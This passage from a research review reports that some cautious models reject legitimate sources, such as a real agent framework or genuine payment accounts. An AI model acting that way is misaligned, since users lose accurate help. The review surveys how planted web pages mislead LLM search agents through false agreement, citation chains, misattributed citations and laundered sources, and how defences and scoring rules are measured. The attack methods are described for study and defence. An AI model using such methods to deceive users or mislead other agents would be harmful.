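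MuSiQue also looks less exposed when measured by the drop in accuracy, since an agent that rarely answers correctly has few correct answers to lose. The DeepSeek agent lost 9 points on MuSiQue and 22 on HotpotQA, and all four agents lost the least on MuSiQue.

### Steering a research plan

Agents that write long reports usually split a question into sub-questions, and a planted document can influence which ones they choose. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted sets of up to five documents, each written to support one step of a false story. Together they look like several sources reaching the same conclusion. If an agent's first search returns some of these documents, the agent may add a sub-question about the false story, and the search for that sub-question is likely to return more of the set.

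The test used 25 questions and an open-source agent called gpt-researcher. Because a report can be partly wrong, its score was the share of its claims that matched claims in the planted documents. Explanations and overall framing were weighted more than simple facts. With five planted documents alongside real web results, the score was 26.4%. Some of the matching claims may be true, because each planted document starts from an uncontroversial premise.

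With three planted documents, the contamination score stayed between 13% and 16% at all four search depths tested. In shallow reports the agent openly adopted the planted point of view, while in deeper ones it presented the same material as ordinary fact, which a reader would find harder to spot. The share of planted documents among the search results mattered more than their number, so an agent that reads few sources is easier to steer.

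A planted page can change an agent's plan without containing a false story or a command. Luo and colleagues invented a measure for comparing products and planted pages that used it. An agent that adopts the measure judges the products by a standard the attacker chose. In 3,520 simulated research runs, the attacker's product came first in 16% to 28% of reports. Planted instructions and ordinary promotional pages had almost no effect on the same budget.

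This supports Schlichtkrull's (2025) argument that attackers can manipulate an agent with biased or false information alone, and that defences which look for hidden commands will miss this kind of attack. Research has been slow to follow this up. Only about a quarter of the studies in Luo and colleagues' survey involve planning, and none tests planted documents from start to finish on a commercial product.

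### One false page among thousands of articles

For *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four artificial webs containing thousands of linked articles and removed any question that a strong model could answer without searching. In the attack, they added one article with detailed but false claims to the top of the agent's first search results. The agent could still check those claims, because the true articles remained available and the number of searches was practically unlimited. They ran each of the 587 questions ten times per condition.

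| Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it | Average tool calls, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 / 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 / 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 / 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 / 1.13 |

GPT-5 lost the most points, although GPT-4o lost a larger share of its correct answers (86%, against 72% for GPT-5). The agents hardly searched more than usual, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. People who tried a small sample of the questions scored 98% without the false page and 93% with it, so the task was still possible.

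Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, rarely used the tools and answered nearly every question wrong in both conditions, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Shah and Ozgur always placed the false page first, so their experiment cannot support their suggestion that agents treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied the rank in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They planted pages promoting a particular product or service and counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended it. With Gemini 3 Flash and three planted pages, moving the pages up or down the ten results had no significant effect.

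The number of apparently independent sources mattered much more than their search rank. When the planted pages looked like separate institutions, news sites and forums, the attack's success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference. The tests used recommendation tasks on one model, so rank could still matter for factual questions. Still, three seemingly independent pages that agree may be more dangerous than one top-ranked page.

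Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, found that the effect of adding false passages soon levels off. Their agents used ten retrieved passages to judge whether claims were true. Excluding cases where the agent declined to decide, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 7.9% with no false passages to 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. False passages in the neutral tone of a news agency led to more wrong verdicts (54.8%) than formal ones full of citations (42.4%) or vague rumours (36.9%).

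### True pages that answer a different question

A planted page can mislead an agent even if everything on it is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took benchmark questions and wrote close variants with different answers, then added pages that answered the variants correctly. In the lighthouse example, such a page might state that the first keeper of the Velmora Lighthouse died in Dunhallow, and an agent that answered "Dunhallow" would be giving a true fact about the wrong person.

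They tested three models on four benchmarks, with 100 questions each. Adding the pages lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The effect was much smaller than the one Shah and Ozgur found, as one would expect when nothing in the pages contradicts the right answer.

The largest drop was for Tongyi Deep Research on XBench, a set of questions that require extensive searching. Its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0%, and it gave the variant's answer in 27.0% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the same questions fell only from 74.3% to 71.0%. The added pages appeared in both models' search results in all 100 runs that the researchers examined, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in two. An agent can therefore avoid some attacks by being selective about which results it opens.

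Tongyi gave the variant's answer on 41.3% of the XBench questions it had got wrong without the added pages, compared with 20.7% of those it had got right. This somewhat supports the idea that uncertain agents are easier to mislead, which might also apply to KidnapRAG's results on MuSiQue.

True pages can also redirect a search. Tongyi had to find a compound's identification number in the chemical database PubChem. It correctly identified the variant's answer, 325.8, as a molecular weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong identification number. The extra material sometimes helped. Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it used the variant's answer as a clue.

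The page may have more effect when it appears late in the search, but the evidence is thin. Tongyi gave the variant's answer to 15 of 100 questions when the page appeared late and to 9 when it appeared early. That difference could be due to chance, and Salesforce found that timing had little effect with false pages.

Pages that were once true can also mislead models. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents overrode GPT-5.5's correct answers on 74 of 83 medical items but only 12 of 46 legal items. Without the documents, the model was right at least 92% of the time in every field tested. No attacker had to write these documents, and checking whether the publisher is reputable might not catch them.

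### False content and false trails

An attacker can also waste an agent's effort without changing its beliefs. Zhan and colleagues added fake papers to a network of real academic citations, with references that led from one fake paper to the next and back to the start. They compared how well agents resisted these trails and false passages. The table shows results for the newer models they tested, on about 100 cases each. In the first column, five of the ten passages were false.

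| Model | Wrong verdicts with false passages | Runs that visited a fake paper | Share of steps spent on fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

In Zhan and colleagues' results, the two models with the fewest wrong verdicts also visited fake papers least often. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong verdicts (36.2%) and visited fake papers in 25.3% of runs, while GPT-4o did worse on both (58.0% and 94.6%). These results do not support their conclusion that resisting one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other.

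The apparent exception is Llama 3 70B, which gave wrong verdicts 55.3% of the time but visited fake papers in only 5.6% of runs. This was mainly because it usually didn't do the task. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only eight of 450 runs, and it visited a fake paper in seven of those. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend treating models that seldom use their tools as untested. That would also be sensible for o4-mini and o1-mini in the artificial webs.

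The figures do support the weaker conclusion that a model can be good at rejecting false content and still follow fake references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the newer models at judging claims, but it followed a fake reference in more than half of its runs.

Each agent had only ten tool calls, so the trails were not literally endless. Older models that entered a trail spent about two of their four retrieval calls on fake papers. On a multi-hop question, that could leave an agent with too few searches to finish the chain. The experiment does not test this, since the two attacks used different tasks and neither was a multi-hop benchmark.

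### Differences between models

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of attack. Chen, Ren and colleagues compared 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which service to use for a legal problem. They tested six kinds of attack on each question. The planted pages always appeared in the results of the first search, so the attack success rates measure only how often the agent accepted their claims.

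The overall rate in the table is a share of all 264 attacks on a model. The other columns show the three most effective kinds of attack, each tested on the 44 questions. "Fake authority" is a page that imitates an institution, and "false agreement" is three pages that seem to be independent and support each other. In a "citation chain", a review cites the fake authority and a forum post cites both.

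| Model | Overall | Fake authority | False agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

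The overall rates understate what a competent attacker could do, because half of the attacks rarely worked. Instructions hidden in a page's code succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, compared with 37.2% for citation chains. An attacker who knew which model was searching could pick the attack that works best on it, which would fool Gemini 3 Flash more than 70% of the time.

Searching more did not reliably protect a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 4.9 searches per question, more than twice as many as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but was easier to fool. GPT-5.4 mini made only 1.4 and seems to have relied more on knowledge from its training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated, then answered from the remaining results. It was fooled in none of the 264 cases, which is strong evidence that it resists these attacks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%,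 even if all the cases were independent.

In a different task, the researchers planted pages recommending invented add-ons for AI agents, so that a successful attack would lead the user to install one. GPT-5.4 mini, which had resisted nearly every attack in the main test, recommended the fake add-on in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but even with no attack present, it rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. A model with a low attack success rate can therefore also reject good sources.

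Newer models have since replaced most of these, and tests of planted documents on search agents have not kept up. Yang, Song and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in their smaller test, but rewrote search results instead of adding pages.

The closest evidence for models from late 2026 concerns agents that save information from documents for later use. In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), planted documents succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2% of cases and against the older Llama 4 Maverick in 93%. Most of the difference arose when the agents read the documents, since Llama saved something from every planted document. Caution again led agents to leave out legitimate information. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved only three of eight genuine payment accounts, and GPT-6 Luna saved none.

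## Planted documents that make an agent credit the wrong source

If a planted page changes an agent's answer and the agent cites that page, the citation gives the reader a clue. Someone who sees "Dunhallow" credited to P5 can open P5, find an unfamiliar site and look for a better one. The reader loses this clue if the citation is misattributed, meaning that the agent takes the false answer from P5 but credits it to a page the reader trusts.

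Suppose P1 and P2 in the lighthouse example come from a respected encyclopedia, and the agent's searches return P1, P2, P3 and P5. The agent answers "Dunhallow" and cites P1. The citation passes proof of retrieval because a search returned P1, but P1 says only that Tarrow designed the lighthouse. A citation to P2 would also pass, even though P2 names a different town.

The false answer now benefits from the encyclopedia's reputation. A reader who opens P1 will find no mention of Dunhallow, but nothing will direct them to P5, so the planted page can keep misleading others.

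Many readers never check the citations. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), hover and click rates for references were below 25% on every platform. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no evidence that participants noticed invalid references, even when they spent more time on an answer. None of these studies tested a false answer credited to a trusted page.

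### Citations that move while the answer stays the same

A model's choice of citation is only loosely tied to its choice of answer, and an attacker can exploit this. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished whether the cited page supports the claim from whether the model relied on that page. They found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not relied on the cited page.

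Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on search agents. They gave a model a question and five passages, copied four consecutive words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model still named the right actor as the Joker but now cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the article about the actor was still among the five passages.

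The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set of web questions. Search-R1, trained from the same model with a reward based only on its answers, had rates of 12.8%, 13.8%, 13.4% and 4.1% on the same four sets. Two other trained agents were no better overall. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. The agents also could not run their own searches.

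Khan and Bhuyan measured how often copying a few words into a passage draws a citation to it. They conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, though their measurement is not quite the same as a rate of unfaithful citations. Their test also differs from an attack meant to cause misattribution, because the attacker has to steer the citation away from the planted passage.

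### Three conditions for a misattributed citation

Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, designed an attack for that purpose. Each question comes with three sources. Two contain evidence for the right answer, and the attacker replaces the third. The attack has to meet three conditions:

- **Retrieval.** A search returns the planted page.
- **Generation.** The model gives the target answer, although the true evidence is still there.
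- **Citation.** The model credits that answer to a trusted source the attacker has chosen.

In the main attack, a second language model writes an ordinary-looking reference article that states the false answer but contains no instructions. The attacker tries several drafts on the model under attack and keeps one that works, then adds a mention of the trusted source.

The main experiments use three fixed sources, so they don't test whether a search would find the planted article. In a separate test, searches of about 500 documents, far fewer than the web contains, returned the planted article in the top five results 97% of the time.

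The citation condition was the hardest to meet. A convincing article can make a model repeat a false claim without affecting which source it cites. On MultiModalQA, a set of questions that combine text and tables, the article alone made the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-3B give the target answer to 55% of questions, but only 1% of its answers also cited the chosen source. With the added mention and a favourable order of sources, the figures rose to 68% and 13%. Another version of the attack instructed the model to cite a particular source, and it did so only 35% of the time.

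The order of the sources affects misattribution because models cite some positions more often than others. With no attack, this model cited the first source in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. In the version with explicit instructions, putting the trusted source second instead of first, and the planted page last, raised misattribution from 3% to 13%. Guo suggests that an attacker might influence the order through a page's title or date. But under the paper's rules, the attacker cannot rearrange the results, so its main figures assume an order that happens to favor the attacker.

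### Results on two datasets

The table shows the results of the main attack on six open models, with 100 questions per dataset. An answer is "wrong" if it contains the target answer, and "misattributed" if it also cites the chosen source. Figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | MultiModalQA: cites the source without an attack | MultiModalQA: wrong / misattributed | HotpotQA: cites the source without an attack | HotpotQA: wrong / misattributed |
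|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1 | 48 / 0 | 2 | 52 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25 | 68 / 13 | 31 | 58 / 23 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36 | 85 / 64 | 57 | 73 / 49 |
| Phi-4-mini | 41 | 88 / 27 | 69 | 76 / 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 80 / 9 | 78 | 70 / 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65 | 91 / 30 | 86 | 76 / 38 |

In the paper's headline result, the rate of wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MultiModalQA rises from 1% to 68%. The highest misattribution rate in the paper is 84%, for Gemma-4-E4B on the same questions, under the version with explicit instructions.

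The HotpotQA rates look inflated. Even without an attack, up to 13% of answers counted as misattributed, compared with at most 3% on MultiModalQA. The scoring program checks only whether the target answer appears in the text, so it can count an answer that mentions the false option in order to reject it. An attack raised Qwen3-8B's HotpotQA rate by only 6 points, from 13% to 19%.

Guo concludes that vulnerability depends on how readily a model cites. This is clearly true of Qwen2-VL-2B, which accepted the false answer about half the time but didn't misattribute it because it hardly ever cites anything. The relationship is weaker among the other five models. Gemma-4-E4B was by far the most vulnerable but ranked only fourth in how often it cited the source without an attack. Across all six models, the rank correlation between citing and misattribution is 0.43 on MultiModalQA and 0.31 on HotpotQA,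 which means little with so few models. Gemma-4-E4B also follows instructions most readily, which may matter as much as how readily it cites.

### Removing a source to see what changes

Guo proposes a counterfactual defence, which removes each source in turn and measures how much the model's answer changes:

influence of a source = KL(answer probabilities with all sources ‖ answer probabilities without that source)

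KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The calculation ignores the citation labels. The defence then computes

gap = largest influence of any source − influence of the cited source

Suppose the agent answers "Dunhallow" and cites P1. Removing P5 makes the model switch to "Osmere", so the influence of P5 is high, say 4.0. Removing P1 has little effect, so its influence is 0.1 and the gap is 3.9. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the program deletes the most influential source and has the model answer again. With three sources, the check takes four runs of the model.

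The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MultiModalQA were mixed:

| Attack | Misattributed answers flagged | False alarms among answers with citations | Misattribution, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 46% | 15% | 13% → 7% |
| With explicit instructions | 77% | 6% | 13% → 3% |

The defence didn't lower accuracy on questions without an attack, and it restored the right answer in about 40% of flagged cases. The same model's results were similar on HotpotQA, where the defence flagged 44% and 50% of misattributed answers in two tests.

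The main attack is harder to catch because the trusted source often does influence the answer. When the cited source has the most influence, the gap is zero and the defence does not flag the answer. Of the attack's 13 misattributed answers on MultiModalQA, the trusted source had the most influence in seven and the planted page in five. The paper therefore also reports a stricter rate of 5%, which counts only those five. The 13% rate is more relevant to a reader, because the cited page fails to support the answer whichever source had the most influence.

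The defence works worst on models that cite a lot, because it relies on honest citations pointing to the most influential source, and these models' citations often don't. Keeping false alarms at 5% would require a threshold of 14.7 for Phi-4-mini and 101.8 for Qwen3-4B, at which the defence catches nothing. With the threshold at zero, it flags 28% to 45% of honest answers. Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B were among the three most vulnerable models on each dataset. Guo does not report thresholds or false-alarm rates for Gemma-4-E4B, the most vulnerable model.

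An attacker who knows about the defence can also make the trusted source more influential by quoting it in the planted page. This raised misattribution from 13% to 21%, and the defence reduced it only to 12%.

A simpler option is to have a judge compare the answer with the cited page. This should catch every misattributed citation, because the page by definition does not support the answer. The judge missed only 2 of the 13 from the main attack, but it also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations when there was no attack, which would make it unusable. Guo argues that such checks are insufficient in principle because they never examine the page that caused the error. They cannot identify the planted page, but the false alarms may be a problem with this judge rather than with the method. Some of the 29 rejections may also have been correct, since the model answered only 46% of the questions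 correctly without an attack.

Filters that detect unnatural text are less promising. They measure how poorly a language model predicts a passage, and the planted articles scored between 12 and 15, close to the score of 10 for ordinary text.

### Many pages with one weak origin

A page that supports a claim adds no evidence if it only repeats another page. For example, five websites might report that Tarrow died in Dunhallow, each citing another, with all of them relying directly or indirectly on a forum post whose author was guessing. An agent that calls Dunhallow "confirmed by multiple sources" is treating one guess as five independent pieces of evidence.

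*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models detect this. Every page the agent cites in this example does contain "Dunhallow", so the agent has not credited the wrong page. Such a set of pages can arise without an attacker, although an outsider could also build one deliberately.

The benchmark has 100 invented claims, each with five pages that show which other pages they cite. All five depend on one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum guess or an unsourced wiki edit. Ninety-six of the claims have a matched control, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. The model answers a question and says how well established the answer is, and an LLM judge decides whether it presents the claim as established. Doing so is a mistake when the origin is weak but correct in the controls, so a model can't do well by doubting everything.

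The wording of a weak origin often reveals that it is weak, so Jiao and colleagues isolated the effect of citations with another 100 pairs in which every page has the same neutral style and only two citation links differ. In one version of each pair, the links lead back to a single origin, and in the other they lead back to two. The table shows how often each model called the claim established, in percent.

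| Model | Weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
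| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

Five models almost never fell for the weak origins, but only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers much when nothing but the links differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 2% to 68% once the origin stopped sounding unreliable, so it had mainly been reacting to the wording. The last column is harder to interpret, because a cautious model might reasonably doubt a claim that rests on two unfamiliar records.

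Some models can recognise that a claim has a weak origin and still call it established. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 weak cases, yet in its ordinary answers it called the claim established in 72 of them. That number was 76 when it answered from its own written summary of the pages, but fell to 3 when its own label was added to the summary. Jiao and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 label the cases for four cheaper models. With those labels, the four models made no mistakes in 400 weak cases and accepted all 384 controls. They were following the label, and when a weaker labeller made mistakes, they repeated them in 159 of 164 cases.

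The rates depend heavily on which model writes the scenarios. The five commercial models that often failed averaged 67% on scenarios by Claude Opus 4.8, but 31% and 39% on sets by two other models. The tests also supply the pages and show every citation, whereas a website that copies a claim may not cite its source. Models differed in a similar way on twenty documented cases of circular reporting from the real web. GPT-4o-mini called 12 of the false claims established and Claude Opus 4.8 only one, though Opus had learned some of the corrections in training.

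### Four meanings of "citation laundering"

Both of these papers call the fault they study "citation laundering", and so do two others. Liu and colleagues use the term for a citation to a source that was not retrieved. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, use it for citing a relevant source for a claim stronger than the source supports.

| Paper | What goes wrong | Lighthouse example | Check that addresses it |
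|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The agent cites a real passage that no search returned | "Osmere", citing P4 | Proof of retrieval |
| Guo | The agent credits a planted falsehood to a trusted source | "Dunhallow", taken from P5 but citing P1 | Comparing the answer with the cited page; removing sources to find the cause |
| Jiao and colleagues | The agent treats copies of one weak source as independent support | "Dunhallow", citing five sites that repeat one guess | Tracing each page back to its origin |
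| Wang and colleagues | The agent states a claim more strongly than its source does | "Tarrow died in Osmere", citing a page that says she may have | A judge that compares the strength of the wording |

Checking that the agent retrieved the cited page catches only the first fault. Comparing the answer with that page misses the third, because every copy states the claim. Zhao, Hao and colleagues' grader for search answers does check whether sources have independent origins.

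Models that judge whether a passage supports a claim often miss the fourth fault too. Wang and colleagues gave four models 198 pairs of claims, each pair with a cited passage that justified only the milder claim. When asked only whether the passage supported each claim, the models failed to score the milder one higher in 47.2% of cases. Asking them about the strength of the evidence cut this to 24.5%.

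### Publishers that outsiders can write for

Another approach is to ask how easily an outsider could have published the pages that an agent cites. Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, did this for questions about political parties in the United States and Japan. They sorted the cited sites by what they call the content-injection barrier:

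- **Low:** social platforms and self-published sites, where anyone can post.
- **Medium:** news organisations and companies, which have editors.
- **High:** universities and governments.

The party's own website and its rivals' websites form two more groups. In May 2026 the researchers collected 3,861 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search. Low-barrier sites made up 12.9% of Gemini's citations on US questions and 17.2% on Japanese ones, but no more than 0.1% of GPT-5's in either country. Claude relied most on medium-barrier sites, which made up 59.3% of its citations on US questions and 37.1% on Japanese ones. The political views in the user's profile made almost no difference.

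In the United States, the models cited a party's own website much less often when the question was about the ruling Republicans:

| Model | Republican Party | Opposition parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 19.8% |

Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to planted content. But the sites cited in place of a ruling party's own website were largely medium-barrier ones, many of them news organisations, where an outsider can't easily publish. Three of the four US opposition parties are also very small. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the Democrats' own website also had a low share of citations, so the difference may depend more on how much news coverage a party gets than on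 whether it is in power.

These measurements can change quickly. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the share of citations on US questions that went to party websites rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for GPT-5 and fell from 28.1% to 16.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The questions also changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the systems.

Neither study planted any documents, so the shares measure exposure, not attack success. The shares also cover only the sites that answers cite. If an agent took "Dunhallow" from a self-published page and credited it to an encyclopedia, this method would record the encyclopedia and miss the page that caused the error.

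## How test conditions and scoring rules change the measured attack rate

An attack success rate depends on whether the agent finds a planted passage and relies on it, whether the scoring rule counts the result as a success, and which cases the researchers include in the total.

### Three rates from the same 100 answers

As before, the true success rate α is the share of questions for which a search returns the planted passage (e) times the share of those on which the agent adopts the target answer (a). This assumes that the agent never gives the target answer without seeing the passage. Scoring errors then change the figure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, derive the effect for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The same formula holds for planted passages:

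measured rate = s × α + f × (1 − α)

Here s is the share of real successes that the scorer counts, and f is the share of failures that it counts by mistake.

Suppose researchers plant one false passage like P5 for each of 100 questions, and searches return the passage for 80 of them. The target answer appears in 50 responses. In 14 of those, the agent mentions it only to reject it, as in "One page says Dunhallow, but the encyclopedia gives Osmere". In the other 36, the agent adopts it as its answer.

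| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The target answer appears in the response | All 100 questions | 50% |
| The agent adopts the target answer | All 100 questions | 36% |
| The agent adopts the target answer | The 80 questions where a search returned the passage | 45% |

So e is 0.80, a is 0.45 and α is 0.36. The first row uses string matching, which checks only for the target's text. It detects every real success, so s is 1, but it also counts 14 of the 64 failures as successes, so f is about 0.22. The formula gives 0.36 + 0.22 × 0.64 ≈ 0.50.

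### Which cases count

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports four rates from one set of outputs. Korn planted one passage for each of 921 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-5-mini answer the questions in several kinds of system. One searches once and reads ten passages. Another, an agent, can search any number of times. A third, a recursive language model, writes code to work through about 2,600 passages from all the relevant articles. An attack succeeded if the response gave the target answer and not the correct one.

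The table shows the results, in percent, for plain passages that state a wrong answer without any tricks to rank higher in searches.

| Eligible questions | Single search | Agent | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.8 | 11.4 | 18.7 |
| The system retrieved the planted passage | 52.1 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| The system was right without the attack | 30.7 | 9.4 | 16.1 |
| Both conditions hold | 49.3 | 14.9 | 16.1 |

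Much of the agent's apparent safety advantage over the recursive model came from not finding the planted passage. The passage reached the recursive model on about 94.5% of questions, compared with 61.5% for the agent. The agent looks clearly safer across all questions, but when both conditions hold, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points, which could be chance.

The 61.5% needs care because Korn counts only the agent's first search, so an agent that finds the planted passage on its third search counts as never having retrieved it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) instead records everything the agent could see. A planted page can appear in a list of results without showing the false claim, so its appearance does not prove that the agent read the claim.

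A single paper can also report the same figure for two different quantities. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), which introduced the WARP attack, says in its abstract that 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text. Its introduction gives the same range for the share of reports that mention the attacker's product, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered text. If the introduction is right, and searches return that text in 57% to 76% of runs, the product appears in between 22% and 39% of all reports.

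### Four answers to every question

Tests of defences often report the share of successful attacks that the defence stops. That leaves out any harm the defence causes. The Aligned RAG Evaluation, which Dahal and Xiong developed for systems that answer from retrieved passages, measures both by collecting four answers to each question:

| Retrieved passages | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| From the original collection | c0 | c1 |
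| From the collection with planted passages | p0 | p1 |

The question, target answer, answering model and settings stay the same. Write r for the share of answers in a cell that count as giving the target. With planted passages present, let P be the share of questions on which the defence removes the target answer, and J the share on which it introduces one. Then

N = P − J = r(p0) − r(p1)

H = r(c1) − r(c0)

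Γ = [r(p0) − r(c0)] − [r(p1) − r(c1)] = N + H

N is the net reduction in target answers under attack. H is the increase in target answers that the defence causes without an attack. Γ measures how much the defence narrows the gap between the two conditions.

Dahal and Xiong tested three defences against passages written by the PoisonedRAG method, using 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Llama-3-8B answered from the top five passages. TrustRAG filters suspicious passages, then has the model resolve conflicts between the retrieved text and what it learned in training. KeywordAgg has the model answer from each passage separately and combines keywords from the answers. The prompt control only adds an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence. All three were adapted versions, so the results may not carry over exactly to the originals.

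On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, string matching found the target in 60 answers without TrustRAG and in 60 with it. TrustRAG had removed 20 and introduced 20 others. A report that counted only stopped attacks would say that it prevented a third of them (20 of 60). Without planted passages, the number of answers containing the target rose from 17 to 29. In percentage points,

N = 60 − 60 = 0

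H = 29 − 17 = 12

Γ = (60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 12

Γ is positive only because the defence made the unattacked answers look worse. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for N runs from −12 to 13, so TrustRAG could have helped or hurt somewhat by this measure.

| Defence, one planted passage | HotpotQA: target answers under attack | HotpotQA: N / H / Γ | Natural Questions: target answers under attack | Natural Questions: N / H / Γ |
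|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 60 → 60 | 0 / 12 / 12 | 64 → 46 | 18 / 9 / 27 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 → 60 | 0 / −10 / −10 | 64 → 42 | 22 / 1 / 23 |
| Prompt control | 60 → 72 | −12 / −13 / −25 | 64 → 70 | −6 / −1 / −7 |

On Natural Questions, TrustRAG scores better than KeywordAgg on Γ, even though KeywordAgg leaves fewer target answers under attack and adds fewer when there is no attack. Dahal and Xiong therefore recommend reporting the number of remaining target answers alongside N, H and Γ.

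Small software details can matter as much as the defence. An early version of the code saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final responses, so its HotpotQA count was 23 instead of 60, and 26 instead of 91 with five planted passages.

The choice of which questions to count can also hide failures that a defence introduces. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded the retrieved passages as a defence, and the number of HotpotQA questions on which the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded rose from 33 to 38 of the 100 tested. If they had counted only the 33 questions on which the attack worked without the defence, the number of successes could not have risen.

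### Mentioning an answer and adopting it

Dahal and Xiong then had an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each of the same saved answers endorsed the target. It could also reply "uncertain". The table gives counts out of 100 under attack with one planted passage.

| Defence | HotpotQA: string match | HotpotQA: judge, yes / uncertain | Natural Questions: string match | Natural Questions: judge, yes / uncertain |
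|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 / 9 | 64 | 42 / 11 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 / 10 | 46 | 7 / 11 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 / 13 | 42 | 20 / 13 |
| Prompt control | 72 | 61 / 10 | 70 | 55 / 13 |

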